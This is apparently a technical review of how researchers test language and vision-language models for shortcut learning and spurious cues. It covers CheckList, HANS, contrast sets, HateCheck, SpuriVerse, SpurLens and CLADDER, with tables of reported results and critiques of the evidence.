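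Rewording a test can also help check whether a model was trained on its published wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) measured whether language models rate places differently on qualities such as intelligence. GPT-6 Luna showed almost no bias, which could have meant that its developers had trained it on the published wording. Testing four rewordings gave no sign of this, since the model was no less biased under the original template than under the others. The rewordings did change how often it refused to answer. For ratings of intelligence at given coordinates, reversing the scale raised refusals from 10% to 61%.

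### Later models on the original suites

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested several later models on the three original suites in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023). Each score below is the harmonic mean, as a percentage, of the average pass rate on the suite and the score on ordinary data. The figures for BERT come from their other study, which used different parts of the data, so small differences between BERT and the other models mean little.

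| Model | Sentiment | Question pairs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for each task | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Flan-T5 Small (80 million parameters) | 72.7 | 71.1 | 49.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL (3 billion) | 90.8 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| Flan-T5 XXL (11 billion) | 82.1 | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 93.1 | 74.8 | 14.4 |
| ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 91.3 | 77.3 | 64.2 |

The best later models did much better than BERT, though the largest Flan-T5 scored lower than the next largest. ChatGPT's low reading score is probably due to another mismatch between the test and the model. An answer to an ordinary question counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, but a chat model tends to reply in full sentences. Adding a few examples to the prompt to show the expected format raised the score by 50 points.

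The same study added a written rule to the prompt for every behaviour in the suite, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". Averaged over all the models, the rules helped most with conventions of the task, including when to answer "neutral", and did the most harm on tests of negation, antonyms and pronouns. This suggests that some of the original failures occurred because the prompt had not specified what the tester wanted, while others came from difficulty with language that an instruction could not fix.

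All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the suites have been public since 2020, so newer models may have trained on them. Fang, Puerto and Gurevych (2023) built CheckList into *UKP-SQuARE*, a teaching website where students can compare question-answering models such as BERT and RoBERTa. Studies of chatbots have tended to reuse CheckList's approach with new cases. *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (2023) applied all three types of test to factual questions, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on edited sentences. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed between 84% and 88% of the sentiment cases and Gemini between 74% and 90%, depending on the capability. Gemini did worst on changes over time, failing 13 of 50 cases. The 2020 test about an airline that someone used to hate covered the same capability.

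## How do text test suites isolate one named shortcut?

Tests organized by ability, such as CheckList's, show where a model fails but not which cue caused the failure. To attribute a failure to one shortcut, a tester needs inputs on which that shortcut gives a predictable wrong answer.

### Word overlap

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. This rule gives the correct answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It also gives "entailment" when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't entail that hypothesis.

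The training data favor the rule. MultiNLI, a standard dataset, has 392,702 training pairs. In 2,419 of them, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and 89% of those are entailments. In about half of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could learn a second shortcut for those and keep the first.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before:

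| Heuristic | What the model assumes | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept" |

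Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The templates use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, to keep unfamiliar verbs from causing failures.

In 2019, a BERT model trained on MultiNLI was 84% accurate on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it was 95% to 99% accurate on pairs where the heuristics give the right answer. On pairs where they give the wrong answer, its accuracy was 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, and three older networks scored between 1% and 11%.

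The evidence that BERT uses a shortcut is the difference between its accuracy on the two halves of HANS, the entailments and the other pairs. Its overall accuracy was about 55%, close to chance, but a model that guessed would score about 50% on both halves. Linguists scored 97%. Crowd workers found HANS harder, but they were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs, so they weren't following the heuristics.

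BERT did not always apply the rule. It correctly rejected 39% of the false entailments in one template with "and", but none of those that swapped subject and object. HANS has no pairs with little overlap, so it can't show how the same model would answer without the shared words.

### Classifiers that see half the input

HANS works only for a cue that someone already suspects. An easier way to learn whether a dataset contains any cue at all is to train a classifier on incomplete inputs. McCoy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which classifiers saw only the hypothesis and still did far better than chance on standard inference datasets. Entailment can't be judged without the premise, so the hypotheses themselves must contain hints about the label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one such dataset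 the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples.

ISOT, a widely used collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles, is an extreme case. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier only on each article's subject label, such as "politicsNews" or "left-news". It classified every test article correctly because the genuine and fake articles share no subject labels.

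These baselines describe the data, not any particular model. A fake-news detector whose only input is the text can't rely on the subject label, and an inference model given both sentences may not use the hints in the hypothesis. A baseline that scores at chance also doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. For example, a classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect word overlap between the two sentences.

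### Edits that change the right answer

One can test a particular model by leaving possible cues in place and changing the right answer. Gardner and colleagues asked specialists, mostly the datasets' creators, to make small edits of this kind to test examples from ten datasets. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for example, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of two events and leaves nearly every other word unchanged. An original and its edited versions form a **contrast set**. Some researchers call such edits counterfactual rewrites and also use them as training data.

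A model is consistent on a contrast set C if

f(x) = y for every (x, y) in C

The consistency score is the share of sets on which the model gets the original and every edit right.

Contrast sets detect when a model keeps an answer that should change, which invariance tests miss. For example, a model that calls every review positive fails every contrast set that pairs a positive review with a negative one.

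The table gives results for five of the ten datasets, in per cent.

| Task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Order of two events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Whether a sentence describes two images | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
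| What a prepositional phrase belongs to | Biaffine parser | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row comes closest to identifying a specific shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Random guessing between the two would get both sentences right 25% of the time, but the parser did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied on the words "demanded talks with" and almost never used what followed. The other rows show that the models missed relevant changes, but not which cue they relied on instead.

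Models might score lower on the edited examples because those examples are harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this by testing themselves on four of the datasets, using edits that other team members had written. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. But on a dataset about what words refer to, their score fell by 6.8 points, almost half of the model's 15.1-point drop. Greater difficulty probably explains part of the model's drop on that dataset.

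Most edits took between one and three minutes to write. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the set would then capture that model's weaknesses. The same problem affects the image datasets whose creators used a classifier to choose the pictures.

### Slurs and the names of groups

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) combines contrasting examples with a CheckList-style suite for English hate speech. Eighteen of its 29 tests contain distinct kinds of hateful sentence. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that share words with the hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The researchers chose the tests based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They created most of the 3,728 cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups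 or with slurs. Five people labelled each case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

They tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and the winter 2020–21 versions of two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Right answer | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
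|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| "We are a group of [group]" | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| "I love [group]" | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
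| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

The first BERT labelled 89% of sentences like "I hate [group]" hateful, but also 79% of the neutral sentences, so the group's name was probably the main trigger. It wasn't the only one, because the model also labelled 72% of insults to individuals, such as "You make me sick", as hate speech. Perspective did much better on neutral sentences but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. It seems to have reacted to a hostile phrase next to a group's name, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed the meaning.

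SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little, since it caught only 9% of the hateful ones. But it flagged half of the insulting uses of slurs and 81.5% of the reclaimed ones. The reclaimed cases contain five slurs, and SiftNinja flagged every use of four and no use of the fifth, as a list of banned words would. None of the four models flagged insulting uses more often than reclaimed ones. The insulting and reclaimed tests don't contain the same mix of slurs, but this is still strong evidence that the models reacted to the words and not to how people used them.

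Röttger and colleagues also conclude that three of the models can distinguish hateful from harmless swearing, but their data don't establish this. A model that relied on group names would pass both tests, because the hateful cases name a group and the harmless examples printed in the paper, such as swearing about forgotten keys, do not.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so it lacks the clearest check for reliance on slurs.

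### Does training on a test suite remove the shortcut?

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from HANS's own templates to the MultiNLI training data. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. BERT had been able to learn the right distinctions, but MultiNLI alone had provided too little training signal for them.

A perfect score could also mean that BERT had merely memorised the templates. In five further runs, McCoy and colleagues left six of the 30 templates out of the training data each time and tested the network on those six. Averaging their results over all 30 templates gives a mixed picture:

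| Templates left out of training | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic gives the wrong answer | 12% | 56% |
| Heuristic gives the right answer | 98% | 73% |

After the extra training, BERT generally relied less on word overlap, but it also began to reject true entailments. Its accuracy on sentences that swap subject and object rose from 0% to 100% without any training on that template. Its accuracy on true entailments with a passive premise fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned a new shortcut, treating every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, because the remaining passive examples in its training data all had that answer.

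They also tested BERT on another team's dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, a construction absent from HANS. For pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, training on all the HANS templates raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. This may be because most HANS sentences are short.

### Finding the cue automatically

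HANS and HateCheck both depend on people to think of the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step and then tests whether a given model uses the cues it finds. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. A program keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

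For each remaining cue, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right answer. The line of code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by a large enough and statistically significant amount, the cue counts as one that the classifier uses. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six. These are five of them:

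| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
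| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio measures how much a cue raises the odds of the label. A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava support this by pointing out that neither model used the cue with the highest ratio, but that cue is weak evidence. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than removing the cue above it, which passed the test. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect. Stronger evidence is that RoBERTa's answers hardly changed when three cues that BERT did use were removed.

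HANS keeps the word overlap and varies the right answer. The edits to shared words add the comparison it lacks by removing the overlap while keeping the right answer. Both results point to reliance on overlap, which makes other explanations much less likely, such as models failing on HANS because its sentences are unusual.

In a trial on film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could test had a significant effect on BERT, which suggests that rewriting a sentence does not in itself seriously lower a model's confidence. But six of 100 audited edits changed the right answer. Many edits also remove several cues at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. The search also can't find cues, such as tone, that nobody can express as a simple line of code.

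The procedure also can't show whether a cue is spurious. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the cue with the largest effect was words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. Ravuru and Srivastava make that argument for sentiment words but list the insults as a spurious feature. Names of racial and religious groups, which also had large effects, are much more clearly spurious.

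They then used the verified cues to retrain the MultiNLI models. With the best of several methods, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52% to 65%, even though the training included no HANS templates. RoBERTa's rose from 74% to 79%. BERT reached a perfect score after training on the templates themselves, but this smaller gain is better evidence that it relies less on the shortcut.

### What fake-news detectors learn

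The genuine articles in ISOT all come from Reuters, while the fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma looked for the cues that this difference leaves in the text. A simple classifier based on word counts scored an F1 of 0.994, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of fake articles that a model catches). The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training set. But removing both the name and the duplicates lowered the score only to 0.981.

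Deleting the 1,000 most informative words from the vocabulary still left a score of 0.926. The cue is therefore house style, with weekday datelines on one side and picture credits on the other, and a tester could not remove it by editing out one word.

Verma next trained the models on some subject categories and tested them on others. On the usual random split, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was slightly better than the word-count model. On new subjects, its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell from 1.00 to 0.87, while the word-count model's fell from 1.00 to 0.95. DistilBERT also labelled almost everything fake, although its F1 on validation articles from the training subjects had been 0.9995. DistilBERT, the more powerful model, seems to have learned the publishers' styles more thoroughly than the word-count model did.

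On LIAR, a collection of short political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, all the ISOT models had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles average 415, so the change of format may explain some of this failure, as Verma acknowledges.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, attributes a similar collapse in Urdu to a single cue, article length. In one Urdu collection, fake articles average 117 words and genuine ones 35. A multilingual version of RoBERTa trained on that collection scored 0.93 on held-out articles from it. In a second collection, where both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words, the model labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although only half were. Haroon reports an F1 of 0.005, averaged over the two classes, but labelling nearly every article fake in a balanced set would give about 0.33. A model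 trained on the second collection did much better on the first, with an F1 of 0.77.

A rule that long articles are fake would produce this pattern, but so might differences in topic or style between the collections. Haroon also cut every article in the first collection to 50 words before training and testing, and F1 fell by only 0.007. A model trained on the shortened articles could therefore do well with much less information about length, but the original model may still have relied on it. The shortened articles also retain part of the length cue, since many genuine articles are shorter than 50 words. A more direct test would shorten the articles in the second collection and check whether the original model still labels them fake.

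## How can shortcuts be tested in models whose training data is unknown?

Verma and Haroon could trace a fake-news detector's shortcuts back to the articles it was trained on. Outsiders can't do this with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, because the developers don't publish the training data. Without it, outsiders can't count how often umbrellas appeared with the word "rain", for example, so they don't know in advance which cues a model could have learned.

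A bird classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can sort its pictures into groups by label and background. A model that answers any question in its own words has no such list, so its examples can't be grouped this way. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most methods for finding spurious cues look for examples on which a model does badly at a defined classification task. For a model that gives open-ended answers, there may be no such task. Public benchmarks may also end up in the training data, and a model can then score well from memory.

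When the training data is unknown, testers can start from a model's mistakes. They guess which cue caused an error, then add or remove that cue and see whether the answer changes. UNMASK confirms its cues in a similar way, but it finds them in training examples, which are unavailable for these models.

### Cues behind GPT-4o's mistakes

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes SpuriVerse, a benchmark built from GPT-4o's errors. The team gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four public benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 of these errors that a spurious cue might explain, and two members of the team accepted 194 of them. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella could lead a model to say that it is raining.

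Yang and colleagues checked each suspected cue by using an image generator to make 20 pictures with the same right answer, ten with the cue and ten without. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue.

The generated pictures are the most important check, because the earlier steps are weak. The published prompt for GPT-4o's review includes the claim that the error is "most likely due to spurious correlation" and a request for two cues, so GPT-4o's agreement is weak evidence. But a gap of 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a model's true accuracy were 70% with or without the cue, it would show such a gap by chance about 11% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would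 do so about 30% of the time. Since 64% of the suspected cues passed, chance can't explain most of the list, but it may explain some.

Some entries also fit the term "spurious" only loosely. The largest category, 37% of the list, is "visual predominance", in which the most conspicuous thing in the picture misleads the model. For example, a model might label a person sitting in the corner as jumping because someone else is jumping in the middle. The model may have based its answer on the wrong person, without having learned any correlation.

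Yang and colleagues tested 15 models in 2025. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
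| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

No model beat random guessing on the photographs, and the best score was 37.9%. The low scores are less alarming because the list contains only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o's original score on them was therefore zero, and its later score of 15.3% comes from answers that changed when it was run again. Other models probably share many of its errors, whatever the cause. With only 124 photographs, the margin of error is more than 8 points, so 37.9% is not clearly different from guessing.

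Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the spurious and ordinary questions to the cues. But they drew the ordinary questions at random, so many are easy. The generated pictures without the cue would be a fairer comparison, since the question and the right answer stay the same. The researchers used those pictures to select the cues, but not in their main comparison of models.

### Does training on some cues help with others?

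Yang and colleagues also asked whether a model can learn to ignore spurious cues in general. They trained two models on 70% of the cues, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, so every test question involved a cue absent from the training data. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five random splits.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 11B: unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: unseen cues | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: ordinary questions |
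|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original photographs | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use the whole scene and had previously relied on shortcuts for some of their success.

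A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that models may have learned to choose option B. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that B is the right answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse's questions. When they shuffled the options, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 43.4% to 37.5%, and that of a Llama model they had trained on 641 other questions fell from 50.2% to 40.2%. Yang and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options for their own training. A model that learned only to choose B would score over 60% on unseen cues and do badly elsewhere. This can't explain all of the improvement to 80%, but it could explain much of it.

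The models may also have learned to reject whichever answer the scene most strongly suggests, since that answer is always wrong in SpuriVerse. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) shows how well this shortcut can work. In 620 of its video clips, the speaker's words suggest the opposite of the true sentiment, as in sarcasm. Multimodal models without training on the task scored far below chance in November 2026, but reversing the answers of a model that reads only the transcript gave 94.4% accuracy. The benchmark therefore adds 280 clips in which a facial expression or gesture is misleading instead, as well as control clips with no misleading cue.

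On SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues warned models that the picture might contain spurious features, and asked them to describe these before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on the photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and Llama's from 35.5% to 50.0%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than 2 points, so the models weren't rejecting obvious answers indiscriminately, as a reversed shortcut might have led them to do.

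### Does the right answer show that a model used the right feature?

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) has 2,400 multiple-choice questions about objects in misleading surroundings. Yang and colleagues say its questions are about which feature best identifies an object. They argue that a model could name a spurious feature while using the right one to recognise the object. Conversely, a model can say that feathers identify a bird and still recognise birds by the sky.

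One published example shows a boot in a bathroom and asks what someone is holding upright beside the toiletries. The options are a container for liquids, a small piece of furniture, a personal hygiene accessory and a footwear object. A model that chooses "container" may have relied on the bathroom, but it may also have misunderstood which item the question meant. A second picture of the boot in a hallway would help to distinguish these explanations. *MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs normal pictures with misleading ones in this way, although few of its cases involve spurious correlations.

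MM-SpuBench uses pictures that a CLIP model had misclassified. This puts many open models at a disadvantage, including the LLaVA family, because they use CLIP to process images. The choice of pictures in CounterAnimal put CLIP models at a similar disadvantage. In the 2024 results, GPT-4V, which wrote the questions, had the highest score without extra guidance, 80.9%. GPT-4o scored 78.0%, Claude 3 Opus 77.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%.

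*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports more recent scores of 73.8% for Qwen3-VL 8B and 60.1% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. It also reports 59.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, while the 2024 paper reported 32.6% for a model of the same name and size. The prompts or exact versions may have differed. Either way, scores from the two papers are not comparable, and the 2026 figures don't show whether models have improved.

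### Missed and imagined objects

*SpurLens* avoids relying on one model's mistakes. After GPT-4 has proposed possible cues for an object, a program that detects objects from a written description ranks the pictures by how clearly each cue appears. A model then answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a fire hydrant, for the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking. This gives two measures of reliance for each cue:

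gap for missed objects = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

gap for imagined objects = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

This in effect restores the four groups of a dataset like Waterbirds, though only for the test pictures. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also wrongly reported a hydrant seven times as often in pictures of empty streets as in random pictures without a hydrant.

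For each object, *SpurLens* reports the cue with the largest gap. The table shows averages over 100 ImageNet classes, in per cent.

| Model | Year of release | Object recognised: with cue, without | Object imagined: with cue, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2024 | 93.0, 77.3 | 18.4, 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 95.7, 83.8 | 5.2, 0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2024 | 98.4, 91.7 | 12.1, 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2024 | 90.6, 72.9 | 9.0, 0.5 |
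| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 97.0, 83.3 | 18.8, 1.9 |

Choosing the cue with the largest gap among many makes its effect look stronger than it is. Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects and none of 32 proposed cues has any effect. The difference between two sets of 50 pictures would still vary by about 6 points through chance, and the largest of 32 independent differences would average about 12 points. *SpurLens* compared its gaps with those from random rankings and found evidence of a real effect, but its gaps are probably too large. Measuring each chosen cue again on new pictures would correct this. The results for objects the model wrongly reports seeing are more convincing, because these errors are so rare without the cue that chance would seldom produce gaps of 10 points or more.

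The team warns against using the scores to compare models, since each model has its own set of cues. Qwen3.5-9B had larger gaps than Qwen2-VL on ImageNet but smaller ones on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. On COCO, it reported objects that weren't there in 6.8% of pictures with the cue, compared with 13.5% for Qwen2-VL.

The study also dropped the patches containing the object from the model's input. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of the Hard ImageNet pictures with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak cues. The shape of the gap may have helped it guess, and such incomplete inputs are unfamiliar to the model, but neither problem obviously explains the difference between strong and weak cues. Qwen2-VL also reported the object in 6.6% of completely black pictures, which contain no visual cues that could mislead it.

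*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* extends the comparison to worst-group accuracy. Its four groups are defined by whether an object is present and whether its usual context is present. In August 2026, Qwen3.5-9B was 59.8% accurate overall and 47.5% on its worst group, and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 62.7% and 46.3%. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the larger models would perform.

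### Seeing or expecting?

A model that overlooks something in a picture may be relying on what is usually true rather than on a visual cue. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures that contradict common sense, such as a chair floating above a table. Asked where the chair is, a model may answer "on the floor" because chairs usually are. On multiple-choice questions about such pictures, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 57.3% and InternVL3.5 38B scored 61.0%. Both chose the common-sense answer about a third of the time.

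Ling and colleagues argue that the models detect the evidence but their expectations override it. When a model answered the same question eight times, at least one answer was often right even if a single attempt usually failed. This is weak evidence of good perception, since eight random guesses among four options would include the right answer 90% of the time. Better evidence is that retraining the language component of Qwen3-VL 8B on text alone raised the model's accuracy on the questions from 54.7% to 67.3%. Ling and colleagues report that the model kept its general abilities, which makes it less likely that it had just learned to pick the strangest option.

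*SpurLens* traced part of the problem to vision instead. Simple classifiers trained on the output of a model's image component, without any language model, also recognised objects less well when the usual cues were missing. The two findings are compatible, because a missing street can make a hydrant harder to detect, while a floating chair is easy to see but improbable. So a wrong answer on SpuriVerse doesn't reveal whether the picture or the wording of the question misled the model.

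### Edited questions for language models

For text, testers can apply CheckList's invariance tests to problems that require reasoning. Take the question "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?" The right answer is 31. Different edits test for different shortcuts:

| Edit | Right answer | Suspicious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change "Maya" to "Omar" and "she" to "he" | 31 | Anything else, which would mean that the name matters |
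| Change 3 boxes to 4 | 43 | 31, which suggests that the model remembers the original |
| Add "Her brother has 7 pens" | 31 | 38 or 24, which suggests that the model uses every number it sees |

Strictly speaking, changing the numbers is not an invariance test, because the correct answer changes while the method stays the same. The new numbers also have to be about as easy to calculate with as the old ones, or a drop in accuracy may reflect harder arithmetic.

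A larger study of edited questions, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), examines CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that builds yes-or-no questions about cause and effect from templates. A typical question describes what causes what, gives some probabilities and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions, so no model could have memorised this exact set.

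They found that the templates contain shortcuts. In many questions about the effect of an action, the answer follows from comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". In questions about collider bias (a correlation that appears only because of how the cases were selected), the answer depends entirely on whether the question is worded positively (one thing affects another) or negatively (it does not). To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the question's length and the presence of certain words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

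| Model | All questions | Effect of an action | Collider bias | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7 | 99.6 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

The random forest did better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning, so a high score on CLADDER doesn't prove that a model can reason about causes. But the table shows that the GPT models weren't simply using the same patterns as the random forest. With reasoning, they did far better than it did on questions about what would have happened if one fact had been different. And GPT-5.6 Sol got many collider questions wrong, even though all of them can be answered with a rule based on wording.

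Clarke and colleagues next deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal relations, which a formal solution requires. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on superficial patterns. But the models may have gotten some answers right by inferring the missing relations from the remaining text or from what they know about the story's subject.

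GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four published CLADDER sets, including one with nonsense words in place of ordinary nouns and one with relations that defy common sense. An invariance test like this would, on its own, have missed a model that only compared the probabilities, because changing the nouns doesn't change the numbers.

Smaller edits sometimes had much larger effects. Clarke and colleagues deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from questions to GPT-5.2 and ran each version 100 times. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered accuracy from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, the model was right only 8% of the time before any deletion. The repeated runs show that these differences came from the wording rather than from ordinary variation between answers. They don't identify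 a particular shortcut, because no single kind of word had the same effect in every question.

### When the test is public

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely scored high because they had learned CLADDER's patterns from published examples. More than 20 other evaluations have used its data, and copies have spread through public repositories. Four open models that had probably never seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 published examples, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000, above 94%. Fresh questions therefore prevent a model from recalling answers, but it can still learn how the generator writes questions.

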